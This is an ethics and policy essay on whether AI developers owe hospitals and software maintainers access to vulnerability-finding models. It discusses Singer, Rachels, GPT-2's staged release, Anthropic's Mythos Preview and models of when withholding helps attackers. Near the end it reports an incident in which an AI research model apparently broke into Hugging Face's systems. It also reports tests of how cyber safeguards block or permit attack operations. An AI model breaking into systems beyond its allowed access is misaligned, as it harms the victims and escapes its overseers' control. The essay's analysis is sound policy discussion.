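Invented figures make the case easier to test. Suppose it would cost the developer $20,000 in computing and staff time to run its model on the hospital's code. There is a 10 percent chance that criminals will shut the hospital down in the next year, and four patients would die if they did. A scan would let the maintainer prevent half of such attacks. It therefore has a 5 percent chance of saving four people, which is 0.2 lives on average, or one life per $100,000. Scanning 1,000 such hospitals would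 cost $20 million of the developer's $10 billion annual revenue and save 200 people on average.

### What strangers owe each other

Peter Singer proposed two principles in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). The strong one is that we ought to prevent something bad from happening if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weak one requires this only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer made no exception for people who are far away, or for cases where others could help just as easily.

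The weak principle requires the developer to scan the hospital's code, because a company of that size gives up nothing morally significant by spending $20,000. It may not require 1,000 scans, because the duty ends when the developer would have to sacrifice something morally significant, for example by taking engineers off work that keeps its own products safe.

The strong principle is generally more demanding, but it might not require the developer to help the hospital. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000, the price of one scan would save four people through the charity, compared with an average of 0.2 at the hospital, so the developer would have to give the money to the charity instead. The maintainer has a better case for help that the developer could not turn into money for the charity, such as the use of computers that would otherwise sit idle at night.

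In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended a narrower rescue principle, which holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if you can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Past sacrifices count towards the limit, so the principle does not require endless small ones. Even $20 million seems moderate, at only 0.2 percent of the developer's revenue. It is less clear that the hospital is in a dire plight, since it will probably get through the year unharmed and nobody yet knows about the flaw. The principle applies much more clearly once criminals have broken in or the developer has found the flaw.

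Immanuel Kant regarded beneficence as an imperfect duty. We must make other people's happiness one of our ends, but we have some choice about whom to help, how, and how much. A developer that never helped strangers would violate this duty, but one that scanned 300 of the 1,000 hospitals might well satisfy it. In that case, the maintainer of the next hospital on the list could not say that the developer had wronged her in particular. Under Kant's duty, she can criticise the developer's general policy but is seldom entitled to a scan.

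### Rachels on letting people die

The case for helping would be much stronger if letting people die were as bad as killing them, as Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979). He imagined a man who has a sandwich he doesn't need and goes on reading while a starving child dies in the same room. The man is a moral monster, and Rachels asked what makes people who give nothing to famine relief any better. He argued that distance makes no moral difference, because relief agencies can deliver the food, and that being unable to save everyone is no excuse for saving no one. If 20 people watched the child die, each would be as guilty as if he had watched alone.

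Rachels meant these comparisons only to weaken our confidence that letting die is a minor wrong. His main argument is that two acts are morally equivalent if the same reasons count for and against them. Killing is wrong chiefly because the victim loses his life, and he also loses it if someone lets him die. Rachels concluded that an act is not worse merely because it is a killing rather than a letting die. Particular killings can still be worse for other reasons, such as the killer's motive.

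Philippa Foot wrote that it would be nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes letting people starve from sending them poisoned food. Rachels agreed that most people see a moral difference between the two, but thought they were mistaken. He suggested that well-off people hold this belief because it suits them, since they can easily live without killing anyone, but saving everyone they could would mean giving up their luxuries.

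Richard Trammell offered two cases as a counterexample. In one, a man will lose $1,000 unless he shoots a stranger. In the other, he can save a stranger by paying $1,000. Shooting seems far worse than refusing to pay. Rachels at first shared this intuition but came to distrust it, because in both cases the stranger dies and the man keeps his money. This reply is weak, since it assumes that only the outcome matters, which Trammell would deny. Someone who shoots a stranger also intrudes on what belongs to the stranger, and that may be a further reason against killing. Rachels admitted he might have overlooked some difference.

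Rachels had a better answer to Daniel Dinello, who described a hospital where one patient needs a heart and another needs a kidney. It seems wrong to kill the kidney patient for his heart, but acceptable to wait for the heart patient to die and then use his kidney. Rachels replied that the doctor doesn't let the heart patient die, because no heart is available and so the doctor cannot save him. Similarly, a developer with no spare computing capacity does not let patients die by denying a hospital access, though it may have to explain what it is using its capacity for.

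If Rachels is right, a developer can no longer prefer withholding on the ground that it only allows harm. But release would not automatically become a duty, because people killed by criminals using a released model would count as much as patients the model could have saved.

### When several developers could help

Trammell also pointed out that someone who fails to save a person leaves others free to do it. Rachels replied that this matters only to the extent that somebody else is likely to step in. A developer can therefore defend withholding its model by citing a rival's only if the rival would actually scan the hospital's code.

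Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that when others fail to help, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose four developers could each scan 250 of the 1,000 hospitals for $5 million. If three of them refuse, on his view the fourth still owes no more than $5 million, and 750 hospitals go unscanned.

Rachels considered a similar case, in which two well-off people are with two starving children and one of the adults will do nothing. He thought it absurd for the other to feed one child, watch the second die and announce that he had done his share. His judgment is persuasive partly because a second meal costs almost nothing and would certainly save the child. To make up for the three unwilling developers, the fourth would have to spend a further $15 million on scans that will each probably save nobody. Murphy's limit is more plausible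 here, because without it every company would have a reason to leave the work to the most conscientious one. Even so, the limit would hardly excuse a developer that had already spent its $5 million from sending a hospital one more email about a flaw it had found.

When only one developer has a model good enough for the scanning, the others can't share the work. Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026, if its account of Mythos Preview is accurate. In June, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's fair share of the work would shrink as they caught up, as long as they also offered their models for scanning.

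### Promises and missions

Developers may also owe help because they have promised it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter committed the company to use any influence it gained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has described its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These statements give outsiders a reason to criticise either company if it keeps the benefits of AI to itself, but they do not entitle a hospital, for example, to a particular model, because a company can believe in good faith that withholding the model is better for humanity.

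In the same document, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, so the document cannot reasonably be read as a promise to release everything. OpenAI's most specific commitment to share was that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

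Anthropic made more definite promises when it launched Project Glasswing. It said it would share what it learned with the whole industry, and would report within 90 days on its lessons and any repairs it could disclose. It published an update after 45 days. Anthropic also said that it eventually aimed to deploy models like Mythos Preview safely at scale, but that it needed better safeguards first. A maintainer who read this could expect Anthropic to work on safeguards, but could not fairly demand the model before they were ready. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards.

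### The right to share in science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Both articles also protect authors' interests in their work. The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, and the United States has not. A hospital therefore cannot use it directly against an American AI developer, though a state that has ratified it may have to help its hospitals benefit from the technology.

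General Comment 25 (2020), by the United Nations committee that oversees the Covenant, interprets the benefits of science in Article 15 as including both material results, such as vaccines, and scientific knowledge itself. It also endorses precaution where a technology might cause serious harm. Under this definition of benefits, a hospital benefits from the model when someone else uses it to find and repair a flaw in the hospital's systems, even if the hospital never uses the model itself. A university team that wants to study how the model works has a stronger claim to access, because repairs made by someone else would teach the team very little.

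Scientists also recognise a duty to let others check their published work. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described in *Nature* AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. They published no usable code. Researchers could use the model on a website, but only for non-commercial work and with a daily limit, and they could not test most potential drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind soon promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so that November and made the weights available to academics on request. By then other groups had begun to release similar models.

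The scientists had a good complaint because the companies had claimed credit for a discovery in a journal whose readers expect to be able to test such claims. This argument does not require a company that publishes nothing about a model to give anyone the means to check it. Anthropic came closer to the AlphaFold case when it announced what Mythos Preview could do. It withheld the details of unrepaired flaws but published a hash of each one, a string of characters computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, anyone can recompute it once the description is published and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic has not altered the description since publishing the hash, but outsiders can judge whether the flaw was serious only once they have the details.

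### Medicines before approval

People who want early access to a model sometimes resemble patients who want a drug before regulators approve it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can allow this outside a clinical trial if the patient is seriously ill, has no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a trial. The expected benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that would make it widely available. A 2018 law lets some patients bypass the agency. Neither route requires the manufacturer to supply the drug, and in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs.

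The conditions about serious need and the lack of an alternative would be sensible for models too. But a patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks his own health and can consent to that, while a maintainer who obtains a model that can break into other people's computers cannot consent for their owners. She might therefore be allowed to use the model under supervision without being given a copy.

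### From helping to releasing

All the general duties so far are duties to protect people, and a developer can often do that without handing over anything. Its options, in rough order of how much control it gives up, are to warn the maintainer, repair the flaw itself, run the model on her code when she asks, let her use the model after checking who she is, release the model with safeguards, or publish the weights. If an earlier option would protect the hospital just as well, the duty to help gives the maintainer no claim to a later one.

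However, a developer cannot always stop at the least demanding option. If it sends the maintainer a warning she has no time to act on, her patients are no safer. Project Glasswing provides evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic reported that by May 22, 2026, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic published only examples and totals, so outsiders could not check the number.

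Its figures for open-source software are more informative. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were in fact high or critical, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often exaggerated its severity. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

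The table shows totals for open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quotes the dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
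| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the percentage is less impressive than it seems. More than half of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through this review.

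VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 entries were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, compared with the dashboard's total of 629. The dashboard's total also depends on what Anthropic has been able to detect, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. By either count, maintainers have repaired only a small part of what the models found.

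Glasswing's partners have reported much larger numbers. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had been released, about seven for every 100 flaws. These figures are not directly comparable with those for open-source software, because the partners verified their own findings and one patch can repair several flaws.

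### Warning and repairing

Warning someone is the easiest way to help them and the hardest to justify refusing. Scanlon thought that if information would greatly help someone and there is no compelling reason not to share it, withholding it merely out of indifference is wrong. If the developer in the hospital case had found the flaw, it could have warned the maintainer just by writing a careful report, and owning the model would not have excused its silence.

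In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. In November it still had many confirmed flaws waiting, which it attributed to limited capacity. Some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Their request is a good reason to delay a minor report to an overloaded volunteer, but a weaker reason to delay a critical one, since the developer could move it to the front of the queue.

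The developer also has to decide when to make a flaw public. Hospitals can then protect themselves, but criminals can use the information too. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic reasons that others are increasingly likely to find the same flaws with their own models, so secrecy protects users for less time. This makes sense when maintainers can repair the software within a month. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor. A hospital's maintainer would need that exception if she could not safely interrupt the wards to install a repair.

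A warning leaves the software's maintainer with all the work of repairing the flaw, so the AI developer may also have a duty to help with the repair. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic includes a patch or other remedy in its reports where possible. Anthropic has also given $4 million to open-source security organisations, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits for using Claude. But credits do not give volunteers an income, and someone who understands the software still has to check that a patch breaks nothing. Even a finished patch protects only the users who install it. In the hospital case, an untested patch that stopped a ward's equipment could do as much damage as the criminals could.

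Companies have made faster progress with their own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The companies may also have had easier flaws to fix. Even so, they fixed far more with a weaker public model than volunteers did with reports from a stronger restricted one. This weakens the maintainer's case for access to the strongest model if she mostly lacks staff.

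### Scans on request

In October 2026 Anthropic began to offer free, repeated scans to the maintainers of important open-source projects. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff and partners had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The service, OSS Scanner, sends its findings to maintainers without human review, so they hear about flaws sooner but have to work out for themselves which ones are real.

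Tests of its accuracy have had mixed results. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. But VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published findings were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is only one project, and its maintainers may have applied a stricter definition of a vulnerability. Either way, they have to spend time on each report.

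A scan on request would meet the developer's duty in the hospital case as described. It costs $20,000 and gives the maintainer the information she lacks without giving criminals anything. But the existing service might not accept her. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits it to established open-source projects with a critical effect on infrastructure or users' security, and describes it as meant for teams that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. An overworked maintainer of a hospital's private software meets neither condition. She would also have to send the private code to the developer, which the hospital's contracts may forbid.

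### Using the model oneself

With vetted access, the maintainer can test every change before she installs it and ask follow-up questions when she doesn't understand a finding. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The developer can still monitor the maintainer's use and close her account if she misuses it. The main limitation is that few people get access. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when its programme had about 200 members.

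A release with safeguards gives everyone else a restricted version of the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. The company still lets people look for flaws in source code they own, so the hospital's maintainer could use a public model for the task she most needs help with.

The safeguards might block a maintainer who wanted to prove that a flaw was dangerous by exploiting it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. With the ordinary safeguards, all 50 attempts were blocked at the first prompt. Four succeeded with the permissions that Anthropic gives to vetted defenders, and 34 with those it gives to vetted teams that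 simulate attacks. A maintainer can therefore pass the vetting for defenders and still be unable to do some of the work that professional testers do. The test measured the ability to carry out attacks, so it does not show how many ordinary repairs the safeguards prevent.

Publishing the weights would give her the most independence. She could keep the hospital's code on its own machines, alter the model for unusual equipment and go on using it if the developer changed its mind or went out of business. But she would need suitable computers and someone to run them, which a hospital with one overworked maintainer may not have. Many hospitals in greatest need would therefore gain less from the weights than from a scan and a few weeks of a paid engineer's time. A hospital has the strongest claim to a copy if it can run the model, cannot send its code outside and has no adequate substitute. The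 developer could give that hospital a copy under strict conditions without publishing the weights, though it would have to trust the hospital's security.

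## When danger justifies withholding

A developer that owes a hospital help may still refuse to release its model if criminals could use it to injure other people. This is the best reason a developer can give for withholding a model, but it is also easy to give without good grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) warned that a company might overstate a risk to justify keeping its work to itself.

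### What a danger argument has to show

To justify withholding a capability because it is dangerous, a developer has to show that the harm would be grave, that release would add to it, that withholding would delay the people it fears would misuse the capability, and that no milder measure would be enough. It also has to review its decision as substitutes appear.

The gravity of a danger depends on more than how bad the worst outcome would be. Crootof suggests asking who might be harmed, how likely the harm is, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and what people would lose if the work stayed unpublished. Even a small probability can justify withholding if the harm would be severe enough. A 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while a near certainty of slightly more advertising spam would hardly justify keeping a useful model from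 everyone.

The danger of releasing a model is its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing substitutes already make possible. If criminals would shut down 100 hospitals over the next year with the tools they already have, and 130 if a developer released its model, the marginal risk would be 30 shutdowns, not 130. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that people should judge an open model's risk against its substitutes in this way.

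Now suppose a rival will publish an equally good model in six months, whatever the developer does. If the attacks come evenly through the year, withholding prevents only the 15 extra shutdowns of the first half. The developer could also release the model with safeguards that would stop 12 of those 15. Withholding it altogether would then prevent only three more shutdowns than releasing it with safeguards. At four deaths each, as in the hospital case, those three shutdowns would still kill 12 people, so withholding may be right. But the developer has to weigh three shutdowns, rather than the 130 it might have started with, against the benefits people would forgo.

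People who download a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so a danger that justifies keeping the weights private may not justify refusing hosted access to the model.

Judging releases by their marginal risk can mislead when many developers do it. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the number of attacks by 3 percent, each can say it added very little, but together they raise the number by 34 percent. DeepSeek's rule that it may publish weights weaker than the strongest open model avoids this problem, because such a release does not make the strongest open model any more capable. A developer that publishes something slightly stronger should consider what the next few developers will publish on the same grounds.

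Crootof describes an asymmetry: a developer can always publish later, but it cannot take back what it has published. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear, but it will be just as true next year, so on its own it would justify waiting forever. Crootof warns that a strong version of the precautionary principle could stop useful technology from spreading at all. Decisions to withhold therefore need review. Commey proposes that developers say in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new weights published abroad, a large fall in the cost of running models, or a failure to deliver the protection that the delay was supposed to allow.

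Outsiders have reason to want those commitments in writing. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Companies that publish weights have interests too. They may want to undercut a competitor, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 shows how a danger argument can go wrong. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a sentence or two into several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced in February that the company would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them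 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to its reasons. OpenAI had published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them. It had let a few journalists use the full model, but not the academics who could have studied the danger. Powerful actors could also build their own version anyway.

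EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In security research, that phrase means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, then publishing. No vendor could fix the public's susceptibility to fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. This was EFF's best objection, because a delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. OpenAI partly answered it in May, when it began publishing larger versions in stages and sharing the full model with partners working on countermeasures.

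Others were already building substitutes. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on interviews with AI researchers, describes several. Between April and late May, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The team did not publish the largest version but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after Grover's lead author looked them up on Google.

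In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2 on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. A safety researcher persuaded him that AI developers would need a habit of caution before they built more dangerous systems, and that he should not be the one to undermine it. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

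In August, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models published a model that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing, which Google had provided free, at about $50,000. They argued that many people could do the same, and that researchers needed these models to counter the misuse of such models. Salesforce, a software company, published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, 264 days after announcing it.

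There was some evidence of danger. In August OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers had judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. But by then the company had published a version about half the size of the full model, and the full model added little to the danger. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the smaller version. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

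Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because malicious people had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model. But the delay mostly affected people with less money and skill, including academics as well as spammers. A government that wanted to spread disinformation could easily find the $50,000 and few engineers needed to build its own. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, conceded that some of those who would gain most from the model could build it themselves.

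Withholding the model even gave people a reason to copy it. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and frightening, which made reproducing it more attractive. The Brown students had to assemble their own training dataset because OpenAI would not share the one it used. By 2023 people were downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

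Danger was a weak reason for OpenAI to withhold the model, because the expected harm was moderate and the delay hardly slowed the most capable adversaries. OpenAI did better at reviewing its decision, since it compared each version with the last and published the full model once others had published similar ones. It also wanted to practise. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them. Practice can justify a short delay when little is at stake, but the company then has to say that it is practising and not let people think the model is more dangerous than it is.

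### Who waits longer

Commey built a mathematical model of who has to wait when a developer withholds an AI system. It covers sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and scattered defenders, such as the maintainer in the hospital case. Each group looks for a substitute. Adversaries might steal a copy, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign system. Defenders often cannot use these routes and have to wait for a substitute they can legally obtain.

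Adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λS a year and defenders at a rate of λD. Commey assumes that both rates are constant, so a group that has already waited a year is no closer to success than one that has just started. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is then 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey proves that restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. (He discounts later years, so early access counts for more.)

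In his baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, there is a 61 percent chance that adversaries have a substitute and a 50 percent chance that defenders do. If the developer had released its model at the start, both would certainly have had it. Release therefore adds 39 percent of the capability's full usefulness for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders. The table applies the same formula to other periods, assuming the capability is equally useful to both groups.

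| Time since the decision | Chance that adversaries have a substitute | Chance that defenders have one | What release adds for adversaries | What release adds for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In Commey's baseline, the capability is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release adds nearly as much for adversaries (0.43) as for defenders (0.47) after one year. If the capability were much more useful for attack than for defence, adversaries would gain more from release even though they find substitutes faster.

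Adversaries would also get the model sooner if the developer released it, so they don't want it withheld. Restriction favours them only in that they lack the model for less time than defenders do. The table also shows that withholding has the most effect in the first few months, when most adversaries still have no substitute, and very little after three years.

### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

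The calculation does not by itself favour release, partly because of casual misusers, who would never steal or build a model but would use one they could download or open in a browser. If a model is withheld, they will almost never find a substitute, so releasing it gives them almost the full usefulness of the capability.

Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in the hands of sophisticated adversaries. After one year, release adds 0.50 units for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, a net gain of 0.11. But casual misusers gain a full unit. If they do more than 11 percent as much harm with it as sophisticated adversaries would, release has made things worse. Each casual misuser is less skilled, but there may be a great many of them.

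A developer who publishes weights because the risk seems justified also cannot withdraw them if somebody finds a far more dangerous use two years later. Commey counts this as a one-time loss against every policy that ends in open weights. He also notes that attackers often need to find only one weak component, while defenders have to check and install every repair.

With all this included, Commey compared four policies at his baseline. Giving selected defenders early access and then publishing the weights with safeguards scored best (−1.07 in arbitrary units). Publishing the weights with safeguards immediately scored almost as well (−1.11), and both scored well above lasting controlled access (−1.46) and publishing the weights with minimal restrictions (−1.96). So withholding a model temporarily can be the best policy even where adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

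The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and lasting controlled access was best in 18.3 percent of them. That share fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3 percent when he widened them. These figures are shares of the assumptions he tried, not probabilities that a policy is right.

The two rates can also fall in the opposite order, as when the defenders are large companies that can buy a rival's model within months and the adversaries are isolated groups who can't. Withholding may then do what developers hope. In one of Commey's examples, λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, and after a year, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. At the other extreme, a foreign intelligence agency may already have an equivalent model. Withholding then hurts defenders without hindering the agency, so only the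 danger from other people can justify it.

### What a head start must achieve

Anthropic defended the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders. A head start works only if the selected defenders finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

If defenders complete this work at a rate of μ a year, the chance that they finish during a head start of τ years is μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)). Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, which means the work takes almost five months on average. The chance of success is then 42 percent with a three-month head start and 70 percent with a one-year head start. A longer head start cannot raise it above 72 percent, because adversaries may find a substitute first. In a less favourable example, with μ at 0.5 and λS at 4, a one-year head start has only an 11 percent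 chance of success.

To show that its delay protected people, a developer therefore has to show how much protection defenders installed, not just how long the delay lasted. Volunteers have patched so few of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software that paying more people to write and test patches might help them more than a longer head start. The chosen defenders also have to cover the systems that criminals would attack, because a head start doesn't help a hospital if nobody scans its software.

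*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study that includes Mythos Preview among its cases, finds that the gap between defenders' and adversaries' models matters, not how capable the newest model is. It assumes that early access leaves the adversary one generation behind. If the adversary has stolen the new model or has a rival's equivalent, early access no longer puts defenders ahead.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. OpenAI later identified the main intruder as one of its internal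 research models, so withholding that model from the public had not prevented the attack. This is only one incident, and it doesn't show how often safeguards hinder defenders.

### How far open models trail

Commey assumed his rates rather than measuring them. The closest evidence he cites comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests between January and September 2025 had indicated a gap of six to ten months.

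A gap of four to seven months is much shorter than the 1.05 years that adversaries wait on average in Commey's baseline, so his figure may be too high. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the institute compared test scores, and a criminal still has to turn a model that scores well into a working attack. The institute also counted from the day a closed model was released. If a developer withholds its model completely, outsiders cannot train their own models on its answers, so they may take longer to catch up.

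The estimate also exposes a weakness in Commey's calculation. He treats the two groups' waits as independent, but when a company publishes weights, adversaries and defenders can download them on the same day. The groups then differ in how quickly they can use the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency can arrange that far more easily than a small hospital can.

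Other open models are cheap to run. The institute estimated that a long cybersecurity test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. These estimates exclude the labour and skill an attack requires, but the cost of using a model will not deter many criminals.

These estimates are most useful to a developer for deciding when to reconsider withholding a model. A gap of four to seven months implies that Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview in April 2026 needed review between August and November. By then Anthropic was already selling the public a newer model with safeguards, so the only restrictions left to review were those on what people could do in a few fields.

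Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how much harm comes from attackers who would gain the capability only through a public release, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Developers could collect some of this evidence themselves, such as how many defensive requests they refuse and how quickly their partners install repairs. A developer that says its delay protects people without ever collecting such evidence is asking the public to take the benefit on trust.

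### When the most optimistic developer decides

So far the developer has been judging the danger alone, but several developers may have similar models. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take a step that affects the others. If each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

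Suppose that releasing a capability would do more harm than good, and that five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten developers, it is about 65 percent.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. A developer that releases what its rivals have held back is in a similar position and should ask what they noticed that it missed.

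Real developers will often make the same mistakes, because they read the same research and hire from the same universities. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong release would be only 10 percent.

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone. A developer could follow it by sharing its evidence with the others, giving weight to their decision to hold back, or abiding by a vote. If release required three of the five developers to judge it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41 percent to just under 1 percent.

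Deferring to the group makes sense only if the group's restraint reflects a judgment about danger. If four developers have withheld their models because they would rather sell access, the fifth learns little about safety from their restraint. An agreement among competitors to withhold also invites suspicion from courts, which distrust joint refusals to deal. And a rule that let any one developer veto a release would produce the opposite error, blocking releases that are safe. If a release were safe and each of the five independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41 percent.

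*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by Bostrom and colleagues' own admission, history does not support their principle. People who ignored a consensus have often turned out to be right. The objection is more convincing where others can correct a mistake. Other people can refute a heretical theory that is wrong, but nobody can recall a model's weights from criminals who have copied them.

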